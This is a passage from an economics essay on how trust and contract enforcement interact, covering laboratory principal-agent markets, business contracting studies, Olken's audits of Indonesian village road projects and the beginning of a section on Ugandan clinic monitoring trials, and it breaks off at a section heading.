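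If the principal deals with the same agent twice and can recognise him, she can pay the high wage in the first deal to test whether he is reciprocal. She expects to earn 6 points from that deal. A reciprocal agent produces work worth 100 points with a probability of 0.7 and a selfish one with a probability of 0.1, so she gets such work in 40 per cent of cases. The chance that he is reciprocal then rises from 50 to 87.5 per cent, and hiring him again at the high wage brings her 26 points on average. If the work is worth only 10 points, she returns to the low wage and earns 9. Over both deals the test brings her about 22 points, compared with 18 from two low wages, so the high wage is worth paying first even though it would earn her less than the low wage in a single deal.

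By the same calculation, a pessimist who thinks that only a fifth of the agents are reciprocal expects the test to leave her with about nothing over two periods, so she pays the low wage both times. All agents then give an effort of 1, so she sees nothing that could correct her estimate. An initial difference in trust can therefore last, even with the same agents and rules.

In the formal model of Bartling and colleagues, the principal's pessimism is correct. If she unexpectedly paid a high wage, reciprocal agents would still do little, because they would correctly expect her not to rehire them after a good result. This is a stronger claim than in the example, where she is wrong but never finds out. The experiment gives little basis for choosing between the two accounts, because pessimistic principals mostly paid low wages. Bartling and colleagues also built the model after seeing the results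 and did not set out to test it.

Optimistic principals did worse in the real market than in the example. Average profit per deal is 10 + 9*e* − *w*, where *w* is the wage, so under strong enforcement the optimistic principals earned about 16 points and the pessimistic ones 22. Leaving out the last five periods narrows the gap to about 4 points. Agents, after subtracting the cost of their effort, earned roughly 35 points in the optimistic markets and 15 in the pessimistic ones. Trust raised the two sides' combined earnings, and the agents received more than the whole increase. This is consistent with the equilibrium account, because profits rose with the wage within the optimistic markets, so a principal who cut wages on her own would probably not have gained. But a pessimistic principal who compared her earnings with an optimist's would have seen no reason to change her mind.

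### When everyone could see the record

In a fourth version, every principal saw the results of all agents in each period, not only the agents she had hired. Bartling and colleagues compare this to a market with reference letters. They ran it only with pessimistic principals, and effort reached about the same level as in the optimistic markets under strong enforcement.

This is because a bad result now reduced an agent's chances with all seven principals, so a selfish agent who was paid well had reason to work even if the principal thought badly of agents in general. In the model, when the damage to an agent's reputation is large enough, the only possible outcome is high wages and high effort, so trust no longer affects which outcome occurs. Trust is therefore most useful when enforcement is strong enough to make cooperation possible but not strong enough to make it the only outcome. However,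 no optimistic principals took part in this version, so the experiment does not show whether optimism would have made a difference.

### How firm the evidence is

The experiment had 629 participants, but people in the same market influence each other, so each market counts as one observation. There were five markets for each row of the table. With so few observations, the broad pattern is clearer than the finer comparisons. The effect of optimism on effort was significantly larger under strong than under medium enforcement only when Bartling and colleagues left out the last five periods of the strong markets. When they left out the last five periods of every market, the result was only marginally significant.

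The participants were mainly students at two universities in Zurich, and none studied economics or psychology. They earned about 48 Swiss francs on average for a session of two and a half hours. The sessions took place in 2011 and 2012, except those for the version with public records, which took place in 2023. The dates matter little for comparisons among the older sessions, but they matter for the claim that enforcement can replace trust, because it depends on comparing students from 2023 with students from more than ten years earlier.

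The surplus of agents may also have mattered. An agent who lost his principal might not find another and would then receive only 5 points. If agents were scarce, dropping one after a bad result would hurt him less and might leave the principal without an agent.

*Contracts and trust* (McCannon, Asaad and Wilson, 2017) found the same relationship in an experiment that measured people's trust with a game and a survey, then observed their behavior in a contract game. Trusting people made more agreements and invested more when enforcement was greater. Measured trust may be correlated with other traits, a problem that Bartling and colleagues avoided by assigning the graphs at random.

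### Can moderate enforcement be worse than almost none?

Bohnet, Frey and Huck (2001), in *More Order with Less Law*, reached a conclusion that seems hard to reconcile with these results. In their game, the first player decides whether to enter a contract, and the second decides whether to perform it. If the first player stays out, each gets 50 cents. If she enters and the second player performs, each gets 150 cents. If he breaches, a random draw replaces a court's decision. With probability *p* he is held liable, and she gets 150 cents and he gets 120. Otherwise she gets 20 and he gets 250.

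A second player who breaches earns 250 − 130*p* cents on average, so a selfish one performs only if *p* is at least 0.77. A first player who enters a contract with someone certain to breach earns 20 + 130*p* cents on average, which is more than she would get by staying out if *p* is above 0.23. When *p* is between these two values, she enters even if she knows he will breach, and he gains by breaching, so honest players earn less than dishonest ones. When *p* is below 0.23, she enters only if she thinks her partner is honest, so only honest players get contracts.

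Bohnet and colleagues assume that preferences spread when they bring in more money. Honesty should therefore spread under weak enforcement and die out under moderate enforcement. Under strong enforcement, everyone fulfills the contract, whether honest or not. Their prediction that moderate enforcement does worst is thus about the long run.

They tested it with students at Berkeley and Harvard over nine rounds, with a new anonymous partner each time. The value of *p* was 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 in the first three rounds and 0.1 for everyone afterwards. Their counts give the following shares of possible deals that the players entered and performed:

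| Session | *p* in rounds 1–3 | Rounds 1–3 | Rounds 4–9, all with *p* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | 0.1 | 3% | 52% |
| | 0.5 | 19% | 13% |
| | 0.9 | 86% | 32% |
| Harvard | 0.1 | 39% | 35% |
| | 0.5 | 40% | 33% |

While the differences in enforcement lasted, strong enforcement did best by far and moderate enforcement did not do worst. The harm appeared at Berkeley after moderate enforcement had ended, and hardly appeared at Harvard. Each row is a single session, so the Berkeley result might be partly due to who took part. The evidence from individuals is better. Of the 69 second players, 33 breached at first under weak enforcement and later switched to performing, while only 4 changed in ways the theory did not predict.

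It is less clear that they changed for the reason in the model. Honesty is an advantage under weak enforcement only if first players can tell who is honest, and Bohnet and colleagues show in an appendix that it otherwise dies out there too. In the laboratory, players knew only how many people in the group had performed in the previous round, and nothing about their own partner. Second players may have noticed that breaches made first players stay out, and performed to keep trade going. But they performed the highest share of the contracts first players entered, 77 per cent, in the final round, when there was no future trade to protect.

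### What a binding contract hides

In a 2002 study of how contracts affect trust, Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan found that people under binding contracts did not take each other's cooperation as a sign of trustworthiness, as Magee (2003) reports in *Doing Away with Lawyers*. Magee gives the example of two competing companies that agree not to use a cheap but polluting process. If the agreement is binding, each can attribute the other's restraint to the contract, whereas restraint under a non-binding agreement is evidence of good faith. The wording of a contract may also matter. Malhotra and Lumineau (2011), in *Trust and collaboration in the aftermath of conflict*, found that control clauses reduced trust in a partner's goodwill, while coordination clauses raised trust in the partner's competence.

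One proposed explanation for such conflicting results is how the rules are made. According to *Trust and the Law* (2022), a review of this research, rules that an experimenter or one player imposes tend to weaken the motivation to trust, while rules that people adopt by vote tend to increase cooperation. This fits the control game, in which agents resented a minimum that the principal had chosen alone. It doesn't explain the market in Zurich, where trust and enforcement were complements even though the experimenters imposed every rule.

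A better explanation is whom the contract binds. A binding wage committed the principal but left the agent free, so his effort still showed what kind of agent he was. In Bohnet and colleagues' game, enforcement constrained the agent, as the minimum did in the control game. An agent who performs because a court would probably make him pay for a breach reveals little about his honesty. Malhotra and Murnighan found the same problem.

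The experiments also differ in whether the principal needs to care whom she deals with. With *p* at 0.5, the first player could expect 85 cents even from a second player who was certain to cheat, but only 50 cents from staying out, so she had no reason to be careful. In the Zurich market, a principal who paid a selfish agent well usually lost money, so she had a reason to look for reciprocal agents, and permanent numbers let her do so. Both studies are compatible with the idea that trustworthy agents do well when principals need to choose carefully and are able to.

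Finally, Bartling and colleagues varied trust at the start and observed what people then earned, whereas Malhotra and Murnighan looked at the trust that remained after people had cooperated under a contract. Both findings can hold for the same contract, since two strangers may trade only because they have one and still learn little about how either would behave without it.

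## Contracts and trust between companies

In the laboratory markets, the researchers decided which promises the parties could enforce, but companies mostly decide for themselves how much to write down. They often settle disputes without consulting the contract. Their informal promises can hold because each side wants to keep the other's business. Even so, detailed contracts and close relationships go together in some industries. It is hard to tell whether one strengthens the other or important deals get more of both.

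### How manufacturers in Wisconsin used their contracts

For *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (1963), Macaulay interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms. He warned that the sample might be unrepresentative because nearly all the companies had plants in Wisconsin and 17 made machinery.

He distinguished four things that two companies can plan: what each will do, what happens if circumstances change, what happens if one of them performs badly, and whether a court could enforce the agreement. Companies seemed to give most attention to the first and least to the last. For example, many suppliers agreed to deliver whatever quantity a customer turned out to need, although such agreements were probably unenforceable in Wisconsin. Seven of the people he interviewed said their companies regularly used these agreements. None of the seven, including three company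 lawyers who knew the law, thought the lack of enforcement mattered.

Many companies also traded without agreeing on standard terms. A buyer would send an order with its own terms on the back, and the seller would accept it on a form with different terms on the back. Ten of the 12 purchasing agents said such conflicts were frequent, and they rarely read the suppliers' terms. One packaging manufacturer checked a sample of its orders and found that 75 per cent of those from 1953 had no agreed terms or formed no contract. In 1956 the figure was still about 60 per cent. The fronts of the two forms almost always agreed on the goods and the price, so the companies could still use them to trade even where a court might have found no contract.

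When something went wrong, people usually negotiated as if there had never been a contract. A buyer who cancelled an order legally owed the seller's expenses and lost profit, but all ten purchasing agents Macaulay asked about this expected to pay only the major expenses. One said he would telephone the other party, because "you don't read legalistic contract clauses at each other" if you want to do business again. None of the purchasing agents or sales managers had been involved in a contract case that went through a trial.

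The suppliers had other reasons to perform well. Most products could be tested, so a buyer usually knew whether he had received what he ordered, whereas the principals in the Zurich market saw only a result that depended partly on luck. A dissatisfied buyer could withhold payment, order elsewhere or complain to other buyers at a trade association. Some buyers sent graded report cards to their suppliers' top managers. Salesmen and purchasing agents had often known each other for years, and a salesman who had to face an angry customer would put pressure on his own factory.

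Companies did write detailed contracts when a deal was unusual or a failure would be very expensive. More than 100 lawyers worked on the 400-page contract for the sale of the Empire State Building. A contract could also help a manager control people in his own company. If a sales manager put a term in writing, his salesmen could not easily concede it later, and the engineers had to deliver what he had promised.

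Some businessmen objected that a partner with a detailed contract will do only what it requires, and that asking for one shows a lack of trust. Agents in the control game reacted similarly to a minimum. But other businessmen were more worried about having to follow the contract to the letter themselves, so they disliked detail partly because they wanted to stay flexible. Lawsuits were rare, but Macaulay notes that a company's legal position could influence a negotiation even if nobody mentioned it.

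### When the future is worth more than cheating

An understanding that both sides keep because they value the future of the relationship is a *relational contract*. Suppose that a machine shop earns 10 a month more from a regular customer than it could earn from anyone else. It could save 60 once by using poor steel, but the customer would then leave. A payment next month is worth less to the shop than one today, partly because the relationship might end before then anyway. Let δ, the *discount factor*, be today's value of 1 to be received next month. The future business is then worth 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10δ/(1 − δ), and the shop keeps its word if

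10δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 60.

At δ = 0.9 the future business is worth 90, so the shop uses good steel. At δ = 0.8 it is worth only 40, so the shop cheats. The shop is honest if δ is at least 6/7, or about 0.86.

The customer has to satisfy the same condition. Suppose she has promised to pay 30 for rush work that no written order covers. δ is 0.9, and the relationship is now worth 5 a month to the shop and 15 a month to her. She will keep her promise because her future gains are worth 135, but the shop will cheat because its future gains are worth only 45. If she pays 2 more each month, the shop's future gains rise to 63 and hers fall to 117, which is enough for both to keep their promises. A higher price can therefore save a relationship that one side values too little, as long as the two together gain enough from it.

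The wish to protect future business can keep two companies cooperating even if neither thinks well of the other. It also helps to explain which disputes went to court. According to Macaulay, the most common business contract cases in the appeal courts were brought by dealers, such as car dealers, who claimed that a manufacturer had wrongly ended their franchise. These dealers had no future business left to protect and had often lost a great deal of money.

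A formal contract can strengthen a relational one by reducing the gain from cheating. At δ = 0.8, a clause that lets the customer withhold 25 for poor steel lowers that gain from 60 to 35, below the 40 that the future business is worth. However, good courts also make it safer to trade with strangers. Suppose they improve the shop's alternatives so much that the regular customer is worth only 5 a month more than anyone else. Even at δ = 0.9, the future business is then worth 45, less than the 60 gained by cheating, so an informal promise that used to hold will fail unless a clause or a higher price makes up the difference.

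Todd Zenger, a business professor, describes a related trade-off in WashU's *Empirical research shows contracts form the basis for trust in business relationships*. Where companies cannot rely on the courts, they often trade only through personal relationships. Those relationships can be solid, but a company that depends on them cannot easily leave for a better partner. A contract makes it less risky to leave one partner and start with another.

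### Do detailed contracts go with close relationships?

Poppo and Zenger (2002), in *Do Formal Contracts and Relational Governance Function as Substitutes or Complements?*, surveyed senior managers whose companies bought information services from outside. More customised contracts went with stronger "relational governance", meaning trust and norms such as sharing information and working together, and the combination went with better performance. This suggests that trust and contracts are not only substitutes, since companies that trusted each other would then be expected to write less.

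Zenger's explanation is that a contract leaves fewer things to trust. If a computer company agrees in writing how quickly it will repair a fault, its customer only has to trust it on matters that are harder to specify, such as honest advice. Malhotra and Murnighan's finding about binding contracts implies that the customer learns little about the company's honesty from a prompt repair, but that good advice the contract did not require can still increase her trust.

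He argues, in WashU's account, that managers who say only the relationship matters may be right about the present, but that the contract may have been vital when the relationship began. Many of the people Macaulay interviewed could have forgotten such a time, since some buyers and salesmen had dealt with each other for up to 25 years. The contract is less likely to have mattered much to companies that had never agreed on its terms.

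Klein Woolthuis, Hillebrand and Nooteboom (2002), in *Trust and Formal Control in Interorganizational Relationships*, followed four Dutch-subsidised innovation projects from start to finish to see whether trust or the contract came first. They chose one project for each combination of high or low trust and a detailed or limited contract.

| Project | Trust | Written agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
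| Pet-food ingredient | low | detailed contract | one partner left half a year early |
| Biological wrapping material | high | letter of intent and project plan | finished on time and below budget |
| Packaging machine | low | standard purchase agreement | partnership ended after two years |
| New drug | high | detailed contract, then a joint venture | four patent applications and a production plan |

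In the pet-food project, the customer needed the new ingredient far more than the supplier needed the project. The customer had found the supplier careless before, so it insisted on a contract that committed the supplier to helping with production. The supplier lost interest, missed meetings and ignored the customer's reminders of its legal obligations. Klein Woolthuis and colleagues conclude that a contract may fail when a company needs it most, because a company that depends on its partner cannot credibly threaten to sue.

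The partners in the drug project had talked informally for ten years before they signed anything. They trusted each other but still wrote a long contract. Besides preventing cheating, it recorded who would do what and prepared for outside events and accidental leaks of secret knowledge. The partners also regarded it as a commitment and called their partnership an "engagement". Trust made the contract easier to write, since they could discuss how to end the relationship without either suspecting the other of planning to leave.

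Of these four projects, one with a detailed contract succeeded and one failed, and the same was true of the two with limited contracts. Both trusting partnerships succeeded and both distrustful ones failed, which suggests that trust mattered more than the amount of detail. But in the successful projects both sides had also invested heavily, and the inventor of the wrapping material and her partners had even pawned personal belongings. In the failed projects, the work mattered much more to one side than to the other. The condition for a relational contract would predict trouble in those projects even if trust had been the same in all four.

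Klein Woolthuis and colleagues argue that business interests alone cannot explain the good atmosphere in the wrapping project, but four cases are too few to tell whether it came from goodwill or from the partners having equal stakes. Confidentiality prevented them from speaking to the companies, so their evidence about atmosphere came from project documents and interviews with outside consultants. A consultant who knows that a project went well may remember the partners as more trusting than they were. This is less of a problem in the pet-food case, because the project plan already recorded the customer's doubts.

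### Clauses that control and clauses that coordinate

Lumineau (2017), in *How Contracts Influence Trust and Distrust*, distinguishes two kinds of clause. *Controlling clauses*, such as a penalty for late delivery, set out rights and obligations to limit misconduct. *Coordinating clauses*, such as a schedule of meetings, define shared goals, assign tasks and help the partners exchange information. Counting a contract's pages or clauses does not capture this difference. Lumineau's earlier study with Malhotra used the same distinction and found that one kind reduced trust and the other raised it.

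Lumineau also treats trust and distrust as separate. Distrust is a confident expectation that the partner will behave badly, which is more than a lack of trust. Someone who knows nothing about a new supplier may neither trust nor distrust it. He adds that people come to trust or distrust a partner both by calculating what the other side stands to gain and by intuition, as when they trust someone because he went to the same university.

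The same clause can make one company less distrustful and the other more so. If a supplier has to pay for every late delivery, the customer can calculate that he has less reason to be late, so she distrusts him less. But the supplier may feel intuitively that she expects the worst of him, and distrust her more. A shared schedule of when each part is due seems less like an accusation, and it gives the supplier a chance to show that he is competent.

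More trust is not always better. Lumineau points out that a company that trusts its partner may stop checking and leave room for cheating, while some distrust keeps people alert. A contract that makes two companies trust each other more may therefore leave one of them less protected.

In practice, many clauses both coordinate the work and restrict one of the parties. One purchase order Macaulay collected forbade the supplier to weld castings without the buyer's consent. The clause passed on some of the buyer's engineers' knowledge of the product, and it also restricted the supplier. The kind of clause alone also cannot explain the difference between the pet-food and drug projects. Both contracts covered meetings, project management and confidentiality, so the failed project had plenty of coordinating clauses too.

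Experiments can vary a contract while keeping the deal the same. *The Hidden Cost of Contracts on Relationships and Performance* reports four laboratory and field studies. In the first two, having a contract led people to expect more conflict and then to cooperate less. In the other two, contracts with sanctions led to poor team performance. The sanctions result fits the idea that controlling clauses are especially harmful, but the first two studies suggest that merely having a contract can reduce cooperation.

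This is harder to reconcile with ordinary business, where nearly every order comes with a printed form. Perhaps suppliers expect such forms and, like the agents who expected a minimum from any principal, do not take them personally. A contract may seem hostile mainly where people would normally trade without one, or where one side adds unusual penalties.

### What each theory predicts

Field studies mostly report whether companies that trust each other write longer or shorter contracts. Puranam and Vanneste use a formal model to show that this relationship is weak evidence about whether contracts help or harm trust, because it also depends on how managers choose a contract.

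Suppose first that a manager wants just enough protection, say 10 units. If her trust in a partner provides 4, she writes a contract that provides the other 6. With a partner she trusts more, trust provides 7 and the contract only 3. More trust goes with a simpler contract, even though neither changes how well the other works. If trust and contracts are complements, so that trust makes each clause protect her better, she needs even fewer clauses.

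Now suppose she keeps negotiating details as long as each round is worth more to her than it costs. The first round is worth 10, the second 6 and the third 3, and each costs 4, so she pays for two. If trust does not affect what a round is worth, she pays for two with every partner, and trust and contract length are unrelated. If trust makes each round worth 50% more, the third is worth 4.5 and she pays for it too. In that case, complementarity leads to longer contracts between partners who trust each other.

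But a contract that damages trust can produce the same pattern. Puranam and Vanneste assume that the first bit of trust is worth more than later additions. Partners who already trust each other a lot therefore lose less when a detailed contract damages some of that trust, so they write more detailed contracts than partners with little trust. If a contract instead mainly stops earlier trust from carrying over into the new deal, as when each side credits the other's good conduct to the contract, trusting partners have the most to lose. They then write less detailed contracts if this effect is strong enough.

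The mixed results of earlier studies could therefore come partly from managers choosing in different ways. Poppo and Zenger's finding about performance is better evidence that contracts and trust are complements than their finding that the two go together, because complements should achieve more in combination.

Even this could come from the kinds of deals that companies make. In an invented example of 50 large projects and 50 small ones, 80 per cent of the large projects have a detailed contract and 80 per cent have a close relationship, while among the small ones 20 per cent have each. Within each group, the two are unrelated. Yet across all 100 projects, 68 per cent of those with a detailed contract have a close relationship, compared with 32 per cent of the rest. A researcher who did not know the size of the projects could easily conclude that contracts build relationships. Good managers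 may also write better contracts, treat their partners better and get better results, without any of these causing the others. And a satisfied manager who rates both the relationship and its performance may rate both too highly.

*Formal Contracts in the Presence of Relational Enforcement Mechanisms* measured detail from the contracts themselves rather than from managers' opinions, using 52 joint technology development contracts in telecommunications and microelectronics. Companies that made deals more often had more detailed contracts, which were also more likely to include penalties. The paper interprets this as evidence that formal and relational contracts complement each other. However, the pattern appeared whether the frequent deals were with the same partner or with different ones, and trust in a particular partner cannot explain the contracts of a company that keeps changing partners.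 Such a company may care about its reputation among all of them, or its lawyers may have learned from earlier deals what to put in the next contract.

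## Auditors and village meetings: road building in Indonesia

Villagers whose officials build a poor road cannot go to another supplier, as a company can when it tests its castings and finds them poor, so they have to watch the officials themselves or hope that somebody more powerful does. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) compared these two kinds of oversight in 608 villages on Java, where about a quarter of the road money was missing. Making a government audit certain lowered the missing share by about eight percentage points. Bringing more villagers into public meetings reduced the losses from wages but not from materials, and made little difference overall. A later analysis of the same data suggests that meetings worked better in villages without audits, but the evidence for this is fairly weak.

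### Who could steal, and how

The money came from the Kecamatan Development Project, an Indonesian government programme financed by a World Bank loan. A typical village received about $8,800, more than its usual annual budget. The villages in the study spent most of the money covering a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel to make it usable in the rainy season. An elected team of villagers bought the materials, hired the workers and built the road without a contractor.

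The team could steal in two main ways, sometimes together with the village head. It could agree with a supplier to put more rocks on the receipt than he delivered. It could also get villagers to work unpaid, as they often do on public works in Indonesia, and charge the project for their wages.

The programme already had written rules against this. The team received the money in three parts, and before the second and third it had to explain its spending to an open village meeting. But only 30 to 50 of about 2,500 adults usually came, and most of those who did belonged to the village elite. Government auditors inspected about 4 per cent of projects. Olken kept these rules and changed only how closely people watched the projects.

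### Measuring the missing money

The team's final report had to account for exactly the amount the village had received, so the report alone could not reveal theft. Engineers dug ten holes at random places in each finished road and measured the layers of sand, rock and gravel. They used these measurements and the size of the road to estimate how much material it contained. Surveyors asked suppliers and recent buyers in the area about prices, and asked workers which tasks the project had paid for and at what wage.

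Olken's measure of missing spending is

ln(reported cost) − ln(estimated cost).

If a village reports spending 100 on a road that the engineers value at 76, the result is 0.27, which Olken reads as roughly 27 per cent missing.

Some material always disappears during construction, and gravel sinks between the rocks. To correct for this, Olken had four short test roads built, measured everything that went into them and then used the engineers' method to estimate the same quantities. The test roads had received 1.75 times as much gravel as the engineers found afterwards. If these corrections are slightly wrong, the estimated level of missing spending is wrong, but the comparison between groups of villages should hardly change.

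### What the audits changed

Before construction began, officials in 283 villages learned that the government's audit agency would certainly inspect their project and read out the results at a village meeting. Officials in the other villages faced the usual 4 per cent chance of an audit. Villages in the same subdistrict were all in the same group, because officials might otherwise have worried about auditors visiting neighbouring villages.

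| Treatment and type of spending | Missing without it (%) | Missing with it (%) | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits: road | 27.7 (3.3) | 19.2 (2.9) | −8.5 (4.4) |
| Audits: road and smaller works such as culverts | 29.1 (3.0) | 19.9 (3.0) | −9.1 (4.3) |
| Invitations: road | 25.2 (3.3) | 23.0 (3.3) | −2.1 (3.5) |
| Invitations: materials only | 20.9 (4.1) | 22.1 (4.1) | +1.4 (3.8) |
| Invitations: wages only | 36.9 (7.7) | 18.0 (7.7) | −18.7 (9.8) |
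| Invitations and comment forms: road | 25.2 (3.3) | 22.8 (2.6) | −2.2 (3.0) |

The numbers in brackets are standard errors, which show how much an estimate might vary by chance. An effect usually counts as statistically significant if it is at least about twice its standard error. The audits' effect on the road alone is just below that threshold. When Olken compares only villages in the same district that had been in the programme equally long, the effect falls to 4.8 points (3.1), partly because this leaves out about a quarter of those groups of villages. With the smaller works included, the estimate stays close to 9 points whichever way he calculates it.

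Reported prices were accurate even in villages without audits, so the missing money came from overstated quantities. It is easier to find out what a load of sand costs than how many loads arrived. The audits reduced this overstatement mainly through the threat of a visit, since missing spending fell about as much in villages that auditors first visited after the engineers had finished measuring as in villages they had also visited during construction.

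Almost a fifth of the money was still missing when an audit was certain. As with the builder, the effect depends on the chance of being caught, which is lower than the chance of an inspection. The auditors found some fault in 90 per cent of the villages, but it was usually bad paperwork, such as a missing receipt or an improper tender, and hardly ever proof of theft. Their work was still informative, since villages with better marks for administration had less money missing, although J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia* reports that the agency itself was often considered corrupt.

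The auditors did not check who got the jobs. Relatives of village officials were 8 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road in audited villages than in other villages, and relatives of the project's head were 14 points more likely. The average for all households was 30 per cent. Officials may have replaced theft with favours to their families. It seems less likely that they wanted workers they could rely on, because people with many social ties did not also get more of the work.

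### Elections and the cost of being caught

Courts rarely punished village officials, so officials who were caught had more to fear from their neighbours and the voters. Olken (2005), in the working-paper version of *Monitoring Corruption*, found that audits lowered missing spending by 6 points (3.3) where no election for village head was due within two years, and by a further 31 points (17.6) where one was. The effect was largest for heads who had narrowly won the previous election. The builder's sum predicts this, since a head who could be voted out has more to lose from the same audit.

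The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Taken literally, Olken's equation implies that an audit would lower missing spending by 68 points in a village where an election was due and the last one had been a tie. That is more than twice what was missing in an average village. The election dates were also not part of the experiment, so villages with an election coming up may have differed in other ways.

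### Were the audits worth the money?

An audit cost $335. Olken adds $134 for the economic harm done by raising the tax and $31 for villagers' time, for a total of $500. The benefits came to $1,213 per village, nearly all of it from a road that lasts longer. He estimates that every dollar of stolen materials costs the village $3.41 in lost use of the road. He also subtracts the $468 that officials no longer stole, because he counts their loss like anyone else's. That leaves a net gain of $245, or $713 if the officials' loss is not counted.

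His simpler comparison sets the $468 of prevented theft against the $366 cost of the audit and the villagers' time. The benefit is again larger than the cost, but only by $102. With the lowest estimate of the audits' effect on the road, they would have prevented less than $300 of theft, which is less than they cost.

### Why fuller meetings saved so little

Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend a meeting without an invitation, which is usually written, and the village head normally decides who is invited. In a third of the villages, Olken's staff had 300 or 500 invitations distributed before each of the three meetings. In another third, they did the same but included an anonymous comment form with each invitation. Villagers put the completed forms in sealed boxes, and a member of the research staff read out a summary at the meeting.

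More people came to the meetings, and the average number from outside the elite rose from 16 to 29. Villagers filled in about 140 forms per meeting. But only about 3 per cent of all meetings led to a serious response, such as replacing a supplier or demanding money back, and the forms raised that share by 1.5 percentage points. Olken calculates that even if each extra response had ended all theft in the village, missing spending would have fallen by less than one percentage point.

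The invitations roughly halved the share of wages that went missing. But wages were only about a fifth of road spending, so this saved less than 4 percentage points of the total. The invitations saved nothing on materials, which were about three quarters of spending by Olken's summary, or 68 per cent of the road's cost in his more detailed account.

Olken's explanation is *free riding*, which means leaving a shared task to others because everyone benefits no matter who does it. He estimates that $100 of stolen rocks costs the village $341, or only about 14 cents per adult. If the team instead keeps $100 it owes to ten workers, each loses $10 and has a good reason to come to the meeting and complain. The invitations also reduced missing wages by less where more of the workers came from other villages and so could not attend.

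The villagers may have lacked both the knowledge and the motive to protect the materials. Olken rejects the idea that they knew more about wages than about rocks, because their suspicions matched overpricing of materials but not missing wages. But their suspicions also didn't match missing quantities of materials, which was how the teams actually stole.

*Internal versus top-down monitoring in community resource management* (Kahsay and Bulte, 2021) found a similar pattern among groups that share forests in Ethiopia. Monitoring and punishment from above raised members' incomes, while monitoring by the members themselves had no effect on average. It did help groups that depended heavily on the forest, although this comparison was not randomised. Olken suggests that oversight by users may suit subsidised food, schooling or medical care, where each person has something to lose. Two trials in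 Ugandan clinics tested this for medical care.

A second problem was *elite capture*, in which powerful local people take over a process meant to check them. Olken chose at random whether schoolchildren took the forms home or neighbourhood heads handed them out. Forms sent through the schools lowered missing spending on the road by 7.0 points (4.1). When the forms went through the neighbourhood heads, who had ties to the village government, missing spending was 2.5 points higher (3.6), which could easily be chance. Villagers who filled in those forms also rated the project better, though more money was missing in these villages. The heads had apparently given the forms to people likely to rate it well. For invitations without forms, the method of distribution made no clear difference.

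### Did audits make villagers stop watching?

About half of the villages with invitations or forms also had an audit. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, therefore looked at audited and unaudited villages separately. They counted invitations with and without forms as one treatment and separated the villages by how the invitations had arrived. The share of missing road spending was as follows:

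| | No extra participation | Invitations through schools | Invitations through neighbourhood heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 30.3% (3.9) | 21.2% (5.1) | 30.5% (4.4) |
| Audit | 19.2% (4.1) | 20.1% (4.1) | 18.2% (4.3) |

Inviting people to village meetings through the schools did nearly as much good as an audit, but added nothing when the project was also audited. The published version, *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2025), reports that the effect dropped by more than 90 per cent. If this is right, audits and participation are substitutes.

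Gonzalez and colleagues explain this with a hypothetical villager who weighs the trouble of taking part against the difference she can make. Suppose a sound road is worth 10 to her and the trouble of speaking up amounts to 2, for instance because it annoys the village head. If her complaint raises the chance of a sound road by 30 percentage points, it is worth 3 to her, so she speaks up. If auditors are coming anyway and her complaint adds only 10 points, it is worth 1, so she keeps quiet.

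The records of the meetings support this only in part. Invitations increased the number of problems people raised and of serious responses in unaudited villages but not in audited ones. They brought 13 more people from outside the elite to each meeting in unaudited villages and 10.5 more in audited ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Discussion of corruption rose equally in both. Across villages with and without invitations, an average of 24.5 people from outside the elite attended meetings in audited villages, compared with 23.9 in unaudited ones.

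Villagers' behaviour might not have changed much. A well-attended meeting cannot deter an official who has already stopped stealing because auditors are coming. This can't be the full explanation, since a fifth of the money was still missing in audited villages, but the remaining theft may have been impossible for either auditors or neighbours to prove.

The difference itself is also uncertain. In the main analysis, participation through schools lowered missing spending by 8.3 points (standard error 3.9) without an audit and raised it by 2.4 points (5.0) with one. The gap of 10.7 points (6.3) is only marginally significant. When Gonzalez and colleagues include culverts and other smaller works, the gap is no longer significant, and participation still seems to save about half as much in audited villages as in the others. The gap also loses significance when they include the villages where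 neighbourhood heads handed out the invitations.

Their claim that participation is almost three times as cost-effective as auditing needs similar caution. They assume that participation brings the same benefits as an audit and costs only $31 of villagers' time, which gives a net gain of $714 per village. In his working paper, Olken calculated a net loss of $41 for invitations without forms, averaged over both routes and over villages with and without audits.

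None of this weakens Olken's case for audits, which lowered missing spending by 11 percentage points in villages with no extra participation. But his doubts about participation may be too strong for places without auditors, which included most villages in the programme. The estimate for those villages also fits badly with free riding. Even ending all wage theft would have saved only 7 or 8 points of road spending, so if participation really saved 8 or 9, villagers probably protected some of the rocks and gravel too.

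## Patients watching clinics: two trials in Uganda

Olken thought users might oversee some services well, including medical care. Two trials in Uganda, about ten years apart, used nearly the same programme to encourage villagers to monitor their local clinics. In the first, far fewer children died in communities that had the programme. In the second, much larger trial, care improved slightly, but people used the clinics no more than before and no fewer children died on average. There was also little sign that villagers monitored the staff more closely. The researchers who ran the second trial think such programmes work mainly where health is very poor, which is plausible, but the evidence is fairly thin.

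### A written pact without a penalty

Government clinics in rural Uganda are supposed to treat people for free. Around the time of the first trial, about half the staff were absent on a typical day and patients waited more than two hours. *Experimental Evidence on the Long-Run Impact of Community-Based Monitoring* (Björkman Nyqvist, de Walque and Svensson, 2017) describes the official system of oversight. A local committee was meant to monitor each clinic, but it had no power to punish anyone and did little. The health office above it could reprimand staff, but only the district authorities could suspend or dismiss them.

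The programme began with a survey of the clinic and the households around it. Researchers put the results on a report card that compared the clinic with others, and used pictures to explain it to people who could not read. Local organisations then presented the card to a large village meeting and, separately, to the clinic's staff. The villagers and the staff each listed what they thought was wrong and what could be done with the money and people available. Representatives of both groups then met and wrote a joint plan for who would do what, and when.

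The organisers called this plan a community contract or social contract, but no court or official enforced it. After the meetings, the villagers had to check for themselves whether the staff were keeping their promises. Like the builder's code of good practice, the plan gave a purely selfish nurse no new reason to do her job, but it gave villagers specific promises to check. If the staff have promised to open at eight, anyone who finds the door locked at nine knows they have broken the agreement.

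### Fewer child deaths in the first trial

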